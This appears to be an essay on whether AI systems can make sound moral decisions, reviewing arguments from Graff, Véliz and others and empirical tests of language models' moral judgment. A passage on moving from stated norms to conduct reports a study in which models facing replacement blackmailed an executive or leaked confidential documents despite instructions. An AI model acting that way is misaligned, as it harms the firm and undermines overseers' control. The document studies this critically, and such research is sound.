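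Suppose the care robot has learned from a thousand refusals. In nearly all of them, the nurses accepted the refusal if the patient was calm and articulate, and questioned it if he was confused. They were trying to tell whether he understood his choice, but the robot may learn to respond to fluency instead. It would then call a nurse about a lucid man with a stammer, and accept a composed refusal from a widower who no longer cares whether he lives. On the morning of the funeral, it might record the black suit on the bedroom door without connecting it with the tablet. A lack of moral sensitivity would therefore change the decision, because the robot would miss a relevant fact or count an irrelevant one.

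One reply is that people and machines can both generalise any set of examples in more than one way, so the important question is how often a system generalises as a sensible person would. Language models have also learned from a large written record of the human form of life, including many arguments about what mattered and why. Graff could answer that people rarely write down what everyone around them already understands. This is a good answer, but it makes the third premise a matter of degree, and only tests can show how often systems fail to generalise sensibly.

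A system can also make up for weak sensitivity by asking questions. If the robot asked "Why not today?", the man would tell it about the funeral, and it would not need to work out what the suit meant. Asking takes some sensitivity too, because the robot has to recognise that it may be missing something. *Discerning What Matters* notes that few studies had tested whether models recognise when they need more information for an ethical judgment.

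Graff makes an exception for restricted domains of public morality, where he thinks artificial moral agents may still be feasible because moral sensitivity plays a smaller role. It might play a smaller role there because public institutions often deliberately limit which facts count, so that they treat people alike. For example, a housing officer should ignore an applicant's resemblance to her late mother, so a program that cannot notice the resemblance is at no disadvantage.

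The care robot is only partly in such a domain. The rule that a competent adult may refuse treatment is public, and it forbids the robot from hiding the tablet in the man's porridge. But it does not determine whether or how the robot should raise the subject again before the funeral. A designer who accepts Graff's view could let the robot apply the rule alone and leave the other decisions to a nurse, though the robot would still need some sensitivity to judge whether the man is competent.

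### Caring about the patient

Sharkey gives a biological reason to doubt that robots could develop a sense of morality. She cites the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality in humans and other mammals to the neurochemistry of attachment. Mammals avoid pain and look after themselves, and they extend this concern to close kin, so a threat to a child makes its mother feel "anxious and awful". More complex social life builds on such feelings, including the pleasure of belonging and the pain of being shunned, and people internalise social standards. Robots have no living bodies and cannot feel pain or care about themselves, so Sharkey thinks they have no concern to extend to anyone else. She also asks how a robot without guilt or regret could reflect on the effects of its actions and change its behaviour.

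Churchland's account may well be right about mammals, but it does not show that good decisions require caring. A proposal by the psychologist Bertram Malle, which Sharkey reports, partly answers her question about guilt. Malle suggests that a robot needs to be able to receive blame and take it into account in its later actions, and that it could recognise violations of norms without emotion. He argues that people need empathy to balance their own goals against the demands of others, but that robots will need it less because they have no tendency to be selfish.

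Malle's last point is less reassuring if the robot's owner has selfish aims. Suppose the company that runs the care robots has promised its clients that patients will take 98% of their tablets. A nurse who had to meet this target might still find it unbearable to badger a man on his way to his brother's funeral. The robot has no such reluctance, and unless its designers gave it some other reason to stop, it will keep pressing him. The human rights lawyer Bonnie Docherty, whom Sharkey also cites, similarly argues about weapons that people hold back from unjustified killing because they feel the emotional weight of harming someone, whereas robots have no compassion and could not truly understand the value of the lives they took.

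The philosopher Jesse Prinz disputes the importance of empathy. In Sharkey's summary, he argues that empathy is not very motivating and is prone to bias, and that people can make moral judgments, develop morally and act well without it. Psychopaths do not refute him, because they lack more than empathy. They have other deficiencies, such as feeling little guilt and being indifferent to punishment. On this view, the robot might even do better than the nurse in one respect, because it need not share her possible tendency to spend longer persuading a charming patient than a rude one.

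But Prinz concedes that moral judgment, moral development and moral motivation all require emotions. He thinks anger and disapproval are more likely than empathy to underlie judgments about offensive behaviour, and robots don't have those either. Sharkey is right that Prinz's argument doesn't undermine Docherty's, because Docherty objects mainly to robots' lack of any emotion.

The argument from emotion is weaker for systems that learn from people, because those people had emotions. A model can learn that badgering a mourner is cruel from what angry relatives have written about it, without ever being angry itself. Prinz could still be right that this is not real moral judgment, but the model would leave the mourner alone either way. The lack of emotion is more likely to affect a system's behaviour when it meets a new kind of wrong that nobody has yet reacted to, or when an instruction pushes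 it towards something it would have advised against if asked.

### Knowing what pain is like

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a system cannot be a moral agent unless it is sentient, meaning that it can at least feel pleasure and pain. The title adapts the philosophical thought experiment of a zombie, which is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray its friends as people do, but would feel no empathy, guilt or pleasure. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of their functions. She also rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents, because she believes a system must be sentient to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. Her view therefore concerns how well machines can judge as well as whether anyone can blame them.

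Véliz's argument begins with how people use their own feelings. Someone considering an action imagines its effects, flinches at the thought of causing pain and takes pleasure in the thought of making someone happy. A machine that feels nothing has no access to what makes pain bad, so it can only follow instructions, which she argues are at best proxies for moral reasons. Programmers might tell it not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, but vaccinating a child is right even though the child cries. They could add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine would still go wrong in any situation that needed an exception they hadn't written.

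Moral zombies don't help show that machines make worse decisions. By definition, a moral zombie behaves just like a person, so a zombie nurse would look after the old man as well as a human nurse would. Véliz can deny that the zombie is a moral agent, but she needs the argument about proxies to show that real machines will judge badly. Her version of that argument has the same weakness as the anti-codifiability argument, because she assumes a machine that follows instructions and needs someone to add exceptions by hand. A model trained on ordinary human writing doesn't need an instruction about vaccinations.

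A stronger version concerns the proxies that learning introduces. Suppose the care robot learned partly from patients' ratings, and patients rated it higher when it accepted a refusal than when it asked an unwelcome question. It would learn to leave people alone. That suits the man with a funeral to attend, but the widower who has stopped caring whether he lives would probably also rate it highly for leaving him alone. Sentience doesn't reliably prevent this kind of failure, though. A nurse whose manager looks only at the medication chart may press a patient to take the tablet, even though she knows what it is like to feel ill.

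It is easier to see what sentience might add if the man instead refuses the tablets because they make him feel sick. The robot, which has never felt sick, can know that nausea stops people eating and leads many patients to give up useful drugs, but it might still treat his complaint as a minor inconvenience. Yet Véliz accepts that a person who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, as long as they have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Such a person learns about labour pain mostly from what others say and do, and the robot can use the same evidence. It would still have no experience of anything being unpleasant, which might make it more likely to misjudge an unusual complaint, but the argument does not show how much more likely.

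Véliz would add that the robot has no motive to help. She follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, and she offers psychopaths as evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee morality. They can report what other people think is right but feel no moral conviction. Some researchers think psychopaths fail to appreciate moral reasons, while others think they recognise what is wrong but aren't moved by it. If the second view is right, their case illustrates a problem with motivation more than with judgment. Whatever serves as the robot's motive comes from its designers, who can make it call the nurse whenever it concludes that someone is in danger.

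Some of Véliz's examples are also out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, which was true of the programs that selected job applicants. But a language model is likely to change its advice about the tablet if someone tells it that the old man is about to leave for a funeral. That change would not settle whether the model takes the funeral as a reason in the sense that matters for moral agency.

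Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that moral agency does not require subjective experience. She distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, or what experiences feel like, from access consciousness, the availability of information for memory and reasoning. She agrees that a moral agent needs access consciousness, but argues that four capacities central to moral agency can exist without feeling: intentional action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

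In discussing intentional action, Semler points out that people hold most of their beliefs without feeling anything. The same point is harder to make about desires, but one popular account defines a desire as whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not the person feels a longing. Many theorists also regard companies as moral agents without thinking they are conscious. Semler does not rely on this comparison, because a critic can reply that companies have conscious members.

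Semler's account of moral concepts bears most directly on how well a system judges. She holds that having a concept roughly means being able to use it appropriately and accurately, and that having a moral concept requires using it in the sophisticated way people do. The care robot would have the concept of refusal only if it could tell a man who will not take his tablet from one who will take it later, even when the man's wording is new to it. An experimenter can test this without deciding whether the robot feels anything. Semler does not claim that existing systems would pass. *Artificial Persons* (2026) takes a similar position on normative competence, the capacity to form judgments and constrain actions in light of a wide range of moral norms. According to the paper, there is no conceptual bar to a non-sentient system having this capacity, and leading language models have considerable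 competence that may still fall short of it.

### Justifying a decision to other people

A different objection is that engineers who only want a system to act as if it were moral leave out the practice of justifying oneself to others. They have to assume that good conduct can be inferred from data they can collect, such as stated principles or many people's verdicts. The Moral Machine experiment, an online survey, gathered 40 million decisions about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It found, among other things, a preference for sparing people of higher social status. A person who expressed this preference in conversation would have to defend it, and might give it up if they could not. Jürgen Habermas held that moral norms become valid through this kind of exchange, in which people ask whether everyone could accept them. A system that copies the survey's verdicts also copies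 their mistakes, but does not take part in the discussion through which people correct them.

This lack would affect the robot's later decisions. Suppose the man's daughter asks why her father missed his tablet. The robot could report that nurses accepted most such refusals, which explains its decision but doesn't justify it. A better answer would be that he was lucid, a few hours' delay carried little risk, and he would otherwise have missed part of the funeral. The daughter might reply that there was no funeral, and that he invents outings when he wants to avoid his medicine. A good nurse would take this into account the next time he said he was going out, without dismissing everything he told her.

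Unlike the systems that first prompted this criticism, language models can give reasons and respond to objections. But the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its decision. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) acknowledges that traditional accounts tie moral justification to conscious deliberation or principled understanding. Drawing on Daniel Dennett's idea of "competence without comprehension", it still argues that people can deploy such a system responsibly without first establishing that it has genuine moral understanding. This seems right as long as the system's justifications are connected to its conduct. If the daughter's objection changes only how the robot explains itself, the robot will sound accountable but her father will still miss his tablets. An engineer could test this, as with the mail agent's refusals, by giving the robot the daughter's information and seeing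 whether its conduct changes.

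## What tests show about moral judgment in artificial systems

### Three early systems

MedEthEx, the program that gave advice when patients refused treatment, learned from a single medical ethicist. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, she rated how strongly each possible response in a training case bore on four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She also marked the response she thought right overall, and the program searched for a rule that reproduced all her verdicts. The Andersons reported in 2007 that their version of the problem allowed only 18 cases. They trained the program on four, and ethicists agreed with its answers in the other 14.

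This was a good result for a method of discovering principles, but it provides little evidence about judgment on a ward. Somebody had to turn the patient's situation into ratings before the program could begin, and that person would have had to notice the funeral. The program also needed one definite verdict per training case, so it could not learn from a case on which two ethicists disagreed.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), by the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield and two colleagues, describes tests of what they called a minimally ethical robot. They marked part of a small arena as a hole and used other wheeled robots to stand in for people who couldn't see it. The rescuing robot repeatedly simulated its possible moves and scored how safe each would leave itself and the others. If a "person" was about to fall in, it drove into their path so that they steered away. It reliably saved one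 person, but when two headed for the hole at once, it saved neither in 14 of 33 trials.

The robot kept recalculating and could not stick to a decision, so it could turn towards one person and then the other until it was too late to save either. Its values were not at fault, since saving either person would have been better than saving neither, and each turn probably looked reasonable at the time.

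Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, designed the ethical governor because he thought robots could eventually behave better than soldiers in war. The governor let a weapon fire only if no rule forbade the attack and at least one rule required it. Arkin and his colleagues tried it in computer simulations, including one in which it blocked a drone from firing on fighters gathered in a cemetery. But the simulation supplied the fighters' identities and the cemetery's location, so the governor only had to apply its rules. On a real battlefield, establishing those facts is harder than applying the rules.

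The designers of all three systems decided in advance which facts could matter. Language models have no such list, so researchers can test them on almost any moral question, but a good result is much harder to define.

### Answers that people rate highly

One way to test a model is to ask people to rate its answers. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. They rated those by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above the human ones on almost every measure. However, the human answers were not a very strong benchmark. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, points out that university undergraduates wrote them and that the test used only ten pairs of answers.

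Dillion and colleagues later compared the model GPT-4o with a professional, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". They found in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025) that Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried to remove differences of style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model for its writing. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes this 2023 pilot study, which used 20 dilemmas from the column. A Knowledge at Wharton account of what appears to be the same comparison lists the judges as 18 ethics experts (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics), 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. All three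 groups rated the advice highly, and those who saw both sources could not tell them apart.

These results are impressive, but useful, well-written advice can still be wrong. Suppose the man in the earlier example asks a chatbot how to get back in touch with his sister but leaves out that he beat her. The chatbot might give a warm, thoughtful answer about patience and forgiveness. Most readers would rate it highly because they wouldn't know about the violence either, and his sister would not be among the raters.

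Raters also usually see only one answer to one version of a question, so they cannot tell whether the model would have said the opposite if the man had phrased it differently. High ratings rule out some failures, since a panel of pastors and philosophers would presumably have objected to monstrous advice, but they are much weaker evidence that the advice is sound.

### Consistency and relevance

Researchers can find some moral mistakes without agreeing on the right answer. People may disagree about whether a nurse should report a colleague who has been drinking at work. But if a model answers "no" both when she asks "Should I report him?" and when she asks "Should I keep quiet?", at least one of its answers is wrong on any moral view.

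Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2024), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no", a bias that people did not show. Dolan (2025) describes the three experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models were more altruistic than people in the common-good problems, but had a stronger preference for doing nothing in the moral dilemmas. The second experiment, with 474 people, used reworded dilemmas, and both the preference for inaction and the bias towards "no" appeared. Both appeared again in the third, which used everyday stories from the internet forum Reddit and included 491 people.

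The bias towards "no" is more damaging than the preference for inaction, because it has no similar defence. Preferring inaction might be a mistake, but many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help, and caution may suit a system that knows little about the person asking.

The fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the version without fine-tuning did not, nor did one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably come from training models to give answers that people like. This is another reason to distrust high ratings, because the preferences that produce them may also have produced the biases. The models are now old, and newer ones may not share the biases, but the method is easy to repeat on any model.

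*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' choices were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Some of the moral views attributed to models may therefore have been preferences for a label, and Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier claims about which views models hold could not be upheld.

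A model can also give different answers to the same question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports GPT-4o's responses to 1,000 repetitions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. The answer was yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and most of the other responses gave no clear answer. For o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, the answer was yes 99.2% of the time. Either answer is respectable, and a person who finds the problem hard might also waver. But a hospital that used such an inconsistent system would treat two patients in the same position differently for no reason.

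A system that always sided with the richer patient would pass a test of consistency, so researchers also need to check which facts change its verdict. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan varied protected attributes of the people in four dilemmas and found significant biases across nine models and 50,400 trials.

In a 2026 paper in Nature, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their colleagues proposed a programme of tests for moral judgment in artificial systems. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Models are trained on most of the published dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer may simply be a copy. The remedy is to write cases that are unlikely to resemble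 anything in the training data, then vary one detail at a time. For example, a lie told to a spouse should become acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but changing the day of the week should make no difference. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

Tests that vary the details of a case require some agreement about which details matter. People who disagree about the verdict often agree on this, for example that the day of the week does not excuse a lie. Where cultures disagree about which details matter, Haas and colleagues suggest that researchers may need separate tests for each culture.

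The results so far give some support to Graff's worry that artificial systems lack moral sensitivity. *Discerning What Matters* criticises earlier tests for using scenarios in which the moral features were already picked out. In its own tests, language models generally did better than people without training in ethics on familiar scenarios of this kind, but several did worse than such people when the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity.

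### Grading the reasoning as well as the verdict

Another approach is to grade a model's reasoning and ignore its verdict. For *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy to write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. In 58.6% of the scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to decide for itself. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria and gave each a weight from −3 (seriously harmful) to +3 (essential).

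An answer earns points for including what it should and for leaving out what it should not, and its score is roughly the share of the available points it earns. For the request for the sister's address, an expert might give +3 for recognising that she may be in danger, +2 for considering whether to ask her first, and −3 for disclosing the address. An answer that recognises the danger and withholds the address (3 points each), but does not consider asking her, earns 6 of the 8 points and scores 75%.

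Chiu and colleagues then checked whether the criteria favoured one conclusion over another. Two groups of experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirty cases are only enough to rule out a fairly large bias, but the result is still decent evidence that researchers can grade moral reasoning without first agreeing on the answer.

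The 14 models in the study did much better at avoiding harm than at reasoning. On average, their thinking traces (the working that a model produces before its answer, or a summary of it) met 81.1% of the criteria about illegal or harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about logical process, which cover how a model weighs conflicting considerations. Scores had almost no correlation with performance in mathematics or programming, so a buyer cannot infer a model's moral reasoning from its general ability.

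Zhu and Lazar think these results make models look worse than they are. A model writing an ordinary answer will leave out some considerations, as a person would, and nobody told it to cover everything on an expert's list. They therefore gave models the same task as the experts, writing criteria for a case. On 100 cases, the lists by three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of what the experts had included, while the same models' ordinary answers captured 68.2% to 71.9%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human criteria broke *MoReBench*'s requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

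The complaint about the original scores seems right. Even the experts' own good arguments had fallen well short of full marks, so a low score need not mean bad reasoning. But the new test may be too easy. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7% of the experts' points, which is more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did. If a measure ranks those two models in that order, it probably rewards long lists of plausible considerations more than judgment about which of them matter. (Lazar also helped to write *Discerning What Matters*, which is much less optimistic about what models notice.)

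Together, the two studies suggest that models can identify more moral considerations than they use when answering. If its owner asked for everything that could be wrong with sharing a sister's address, a mail agent might list "the sister may have cut off contact for her own safety". But this won't protect her if the agent takes the risk into account only when asked about it.

### From stated norms to conduct

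The studies of language models so far mostly examine what models write, even when the scenario describes the model as an agent. *MoReBench* compares models' thinking traces with their final answers, but those answers are not actions either. When scores were corrected for length, models with better traces tended to have better answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.47) and could have arisen by chance. Without the correction, it was only 0.21.

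To test properly whether a model follows the norms it states, an experimenter first asks it whether an agent should do a certain thing, then puts it in a situation where it can do that thing. For the mail agent, the experimenter would ask about disclosing addresses in general, then give it the mailbox and the brother's message without mentioning safety.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 leading models from several companies. The researchers gave each model a harmless business goal and access to email at fictional firms. In some scenarios the model learned that the firm was about to replace it, and in others its goal conflicted with the firm's new plans. Models from every developer acted against the firm in at least some cases, for instance by blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents. Explicit instructions not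 to do such things reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

In tests by Anthropic, some models acknowledged in their reasoning that what they were about to do was unethical, and then did it. The results show that a model can recognise a norm and still break it, which a test made up only of dilemmas would not reveal. They don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the models' options, and newer models may behave differently.

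### Ten criteria for deployment

Brophy's *Black Box Deployed* sets out ten criteria for judging language models by what they do, and suggests how to test each.

| Criterion | What the system must do | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Keep within the range of responses that people can defend ethically | Expert panels assess its answers to varied dilemmas |
| Context sensitivity | Adjust to the social, cultural and practical details that matter | Expert panels assess how well its answers fit the context |
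| Normative integrity | Keep to a set of values and resist biases in its data | Audits of the data, stress tests and checks for consistency |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and its own uncertainty | Ethically ambiguous questions |
| Systemic resilience | Maintain its standards under attack or strain | Deliberate attempts to subvert it |
| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds for relying on it | Results on other criteria, user surveys and records of use |
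| Corrigibility | Change in response to correction | Speed and effectiveness of the change after feedback |
| Partial transparency | Give useful insight into its decisions | Clarity, consistency and usefulness of its explanations |
| Functional autonomy | Handle complex moral tasks without constant oversight | Tasks it completes without frequent human help |
| Moral imagination | Respond well to new dilemmas and question bad norms | Qualitative assessment of its answers to new scenarios |

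The paper applies them to an imaginary driverless bus, which has to wait for a passenger in a wheelchair, tell a fight from horseplay, and resist someone who tries to take control of it with a deceptive instruction. Brophy gave GPT-4o the scenarios and found its answers impressive. This is evidence of how the model discusses such situations, but a different test would be needed to show whether a bus under its control would notice the wheelchair in the rain.

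Brophy also considers the objection that simulated ethics is fakery. He accepts the comparison to an actor playing a virtuous person, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. This is a reasonable answer if the question is whether to use the system, but it depends entirely on reliability. The criteria include no definition of reliability, no pass mark for any test, and no guidance on whether a bus needs a higher one than a chatbot. Brophy admits that several of the capacities are hard to measure and calls the criteria aspirational.

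Some of the criteria also conflict with each other. A system that questions bad norms will sometimes depart from what most people accept, and one that readily accepts correction may accept it from the wrong person. Functional autonomy is a strange requirement to set before deployment, because a system that works without help is more useful but its mistakes are harder to stop.

The most doubtful criterion is partial transparency. Brophy allows a model to meet it with "sound confabulation", an explanation that justifies a decision well but may not describe what caused it. He points out that people often make up their reasons afterwards too. But he wants engineers to use these explanations to find and correct moral errors. Suppose the bus leaves a passenger behind because of his race, then gives the reasonable explanation that it was running late and another bus was due in two minutes. The engineers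 would learn nothing about the error from this explanation and might conclude that there was none.

Meeting the ten criteria would therefore be a good reason to try a system in a limited role, but it would not by itself justify deploying it. People would also need to know how often it fails in the actual job, how bad those failures are and what would happen without it. The system would still need supervision, because corrigibility is only valuable if somebody notices what needs correcting.

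### Which failures bear on supervision

Some of these results have little to do with supervision. If a model gives a defensible answer to the trolley problem that differs from most people's, a supervisor has nothing to correct, and some supervisors might prefer the model's answer. A low score for omitting points from an expert's list is also weak evidence for supervision, unless the missing points would have changed the decision.

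Inconsistent answers call for a check, but not necessarily by a person. A second program can put the same question to the mail agent in both forms and hold the reply if the answers conflict. It will probably do this better than the owner, who sees only one form of the question and has no reason to suspect that the other would get a different reply. Each new version of a model also needs to be tested again. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), which compared 52 models with human verdicts about unavoidable crashes, found that updates did not necessarily bring a model closer to people's judgments.

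An agent's failures to notice what matters morally are stronger evidence that it needs human supervision. They also undermine the arrangement in which the agent refers difficult cases to its owner, because it cannot refer a case it has not recognized as difficult.

An agent's preference for inaction is hard to supervise, even if it seems mild, because an owner who reads the outbox sees only the messages the agent sent and not the warning it should have sent to the sister.

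Breaking explicit instructions is the most serious failure for supervision, because a supervisor's control depends on the system respecting the limits she sets. An owner who carefully reads every reply an agent submits for approval still can't control what it sends if it can find another way to send messages. Better moral reasoning might make these violations less common, but until tests show that it has, it is safer to restrict what the agent can access.

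## Whether moral decisions need someone who acts for reasons and can answer for them

If a program always ranked emergency department patients in the right order for treatment, a supervisor would have no mistakes to correct. Some critics would want a supervisor anyway. They think a decision about who waits in pain should come from someone who cares about that pain, or that someone must be able to answer for the decision.

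### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove and that would not count equally against driverless cars. Besides their argument that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules, they offered one that applies even to a weapon that chooses its targets as well as a good soldier. It runs roughly as follows:

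1. Acting for a reason requires a certain mental state, such as a desire combined with a belief, or the attitude of treating some fact as counting in favour of an action.
2. Machines have no such states, so they never act for the right reasons, even when they do the right thing.
3. It is morally objectionable to let something that cannot act for the right reasons decide who lives and who dies.

Therefore, it is morally objectionable to use autonomous weapons, however accurate they are.

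They did not call for an absolute ban. They thought this objection always counts against autonomous weapons, but that a weapon much better than human soldiers might be worth using despite it.

Purves and his colleagues support premise 3 with a thought experiment about a sociopathic soldier. He never sees the harm an action would do to someone as a reason against it, though he is not cruel. They expect readers to be uneasy about sending him to war, even if he would kill only the people a conscientious soldier would have killed. They expect more unease about a policy of recruiting large numbers of people like him, and they think that deploying autonomous weapons would resemble such a policy. They also appeal to just war theory, which since Augustine has required those who fight to have right intentions.

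The unease may come from a risk the example is supposed to exclude. A man who doesn't care about a prisoner's fear has one less reason to hold back when nobody is watching, and readers may still worry about this even though the example stipulates that he will behave. He also falls short of what people expect of one another, whereas nobody expects a weapon to care.

Purves and his colleagues would answer that an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, unlike a rifle. But this has the odd implication that their objection would apply to a landmine that could tell a soldier from a child, but not to one that kills whoever steps on it. They accept this and say that the objection has to be weighed against the benefit of sparing civilians. Yet it is hard to see what extra complaint a soldier's family would have if he were killed by the discriminating mine instead of the ordinary one.

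People don't usually think a right act needs a good motive. A bored lifeguard who pulls a boy out of the sea because it is her job does the right thing. His parents might admire her less if they knew, but they wouldn't think someone with warmer feelings should have approved the rescue. Her motive affects how much credit she deserves. Purves and his colleagues say one can restate their objection in these terms, as the claim that autonomous weapons cannot perform morally worthy actions. That is probably true, but few people would accept more wrongful deaths to make the remaining killings morally worthy.

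In *Should we stop killer robots?*, Danaher imagines a soldier who has sound moral judgment but is slow and often misreads the situation, so he picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. A machine that cannot use moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Purves and his colleagues distinguish mistakes about the facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision and moral mistakes, and they concede that machines might make fewer of the first two. They still think that a machine that conforms to morality without the right reasons makes moral mistakes. But in 100 attacks, the soldier would strike 15 more wrong targets than the machine, and the kind of mistake makes no difference to the people wrongly killed.

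Motive does matter for some acts, because their point is to express an attitude. Suppose a mail agent sends a condolence letter in its owner's name before the owner knows that her friend's husband has died. The friend will feel cheated when she finds out, even if the letter was perfect. The same is true of apologies and thanks. This is a good reason for the owner to write such letters herself, or at least to read them and mean them. But a hospital doesn't decide who sees a doctor first mainly to express sympathy.

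Driverless cars are a further difficulty for the argument. A car whose brakes fail may have to steer towards one pedestrian or another, and it can no more act for moral reasons than a weapon can. Purves and his colleagues can say that safer cars save enough lives to outweigh this, but a defender of autonomous weapons can make the same calculation. A more promising distinction is that a weapon's purpose is to kill, whereas a car kills only when something has gone wrong. This would protect the argument about weapons but make it irrelevant to most functionally moral systems, including the care robot and the mail agent.

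Even for weapons, the argument doesn't clearly require a person to approve each shot. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers the possibility that an autonomous weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it. If those reasons count, the commanders are like the ward manager with her visiting policy and need not decide on each target. If the reasons don't count, an operator who merely confirms each target won't be enough either.

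### The responsibility gap

Porter imagines an excellent care home that uses robots to help residents stand up. Gerontologists and physical therapists helped develop the robots, which adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while someone is mowing the lawn outside. For no discernible reason, this combination causes the robot to pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists and leaving him in severe pain. It isn't obvious who should answer to him for the injury.

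Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such cases create a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems that neither the machine nor any person can fairly be held responsible. The argument has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have known that it might happen.
2. When a learning system does something unforeseen, sometimes nobody had enough control or knowledge.
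3. The system itself is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.

Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harms that learning systems cause.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this reasoning to weapons. He asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon were involved in what would normally be called a war crime, and argued that it could not fairly be the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. His conclusion that using such weapons is wrong also requires the premise that nobody may use a weapon unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

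A responsibility gap exists only if everyone involved took reasonable care. This distinguishes it from the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a harm that it is difficult to say who was responsible for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor investigation of earlier accidents. Many people had done something wrong, and it was difficult to divide the blame among them.

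This makes true gaps rarer than they seem. Tom's injury may have been foreseeable even though nobody foresaw it. If the engineers never tested the robot in a noisy room, they were probably careless, since care homes are often noisy. Expectations also rise with experience. The Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released one of the first computer worms, which copied itself much faster than he expected. Excusing him may have been reasonable then, but nobody would accept the same excuse now. Likewise, after Tom's accident, the makers of the next lifting robot cannot say they had no idea noise might matter.

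Some harms will still surprise careful people, but that alone does not make it wrong to use the system. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reject Sparrow's conclusion and argue that responsibility is not the crucial moral question about such weapons. Vaccination supports their position. A vaccine may kill one recipient in several million through nobody's fault, and most people think it right to use the vaccine if everyone shares this small risk fairly and the state compensates the bereaved. A serious objection is that a weapon imposes its risks on people who get nothing in return, but this objection is about who bears the risk, and finding someone to blame would not answer it.

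### Whether machines could be responsible

If machines could be responsible for what they do, there would be no responsibility gap. Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, describes two arguments that they can't be. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. Designers and users are also moral entities, and responsibility cannot be shifted from them to the computer. A landmine, for example, is morally important without being an agent. It may kill a farmer years after the soldiers who laid it have gone home, and any explanation of his death has to mention it. But nobody blames the mine, and the people who made or buried it aren't excused because it worked without supervision.

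Two years later, Johnson and Keith Miller described robots as "human-tethered" artefacts because they are never completely independent of their designers. In their example, a person who opens a door for someone carrying a package has done something good, but nobody would praise an automatic door for doing it. Johnson and Miller warned that calling machines moral agents distances people from what they build. Sharkey adds that the decision to let a robot act unpredictably is itself a human decision, even if the robot learned its behaviour through training.

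The door is a weak example for systems with functional morality because it doesn't assess anything. It opens for a burglar as readily as for someone with a heavy package. Dependence on designers can't settle the question by itself, since people also depend on their parents and teachers. But the warning could still be right. If the care home could write "the robot misjudged Tom's movement" on the accident form and close the case, the staff would have no reason to ask who had tested the robot or why it could pull so hard.

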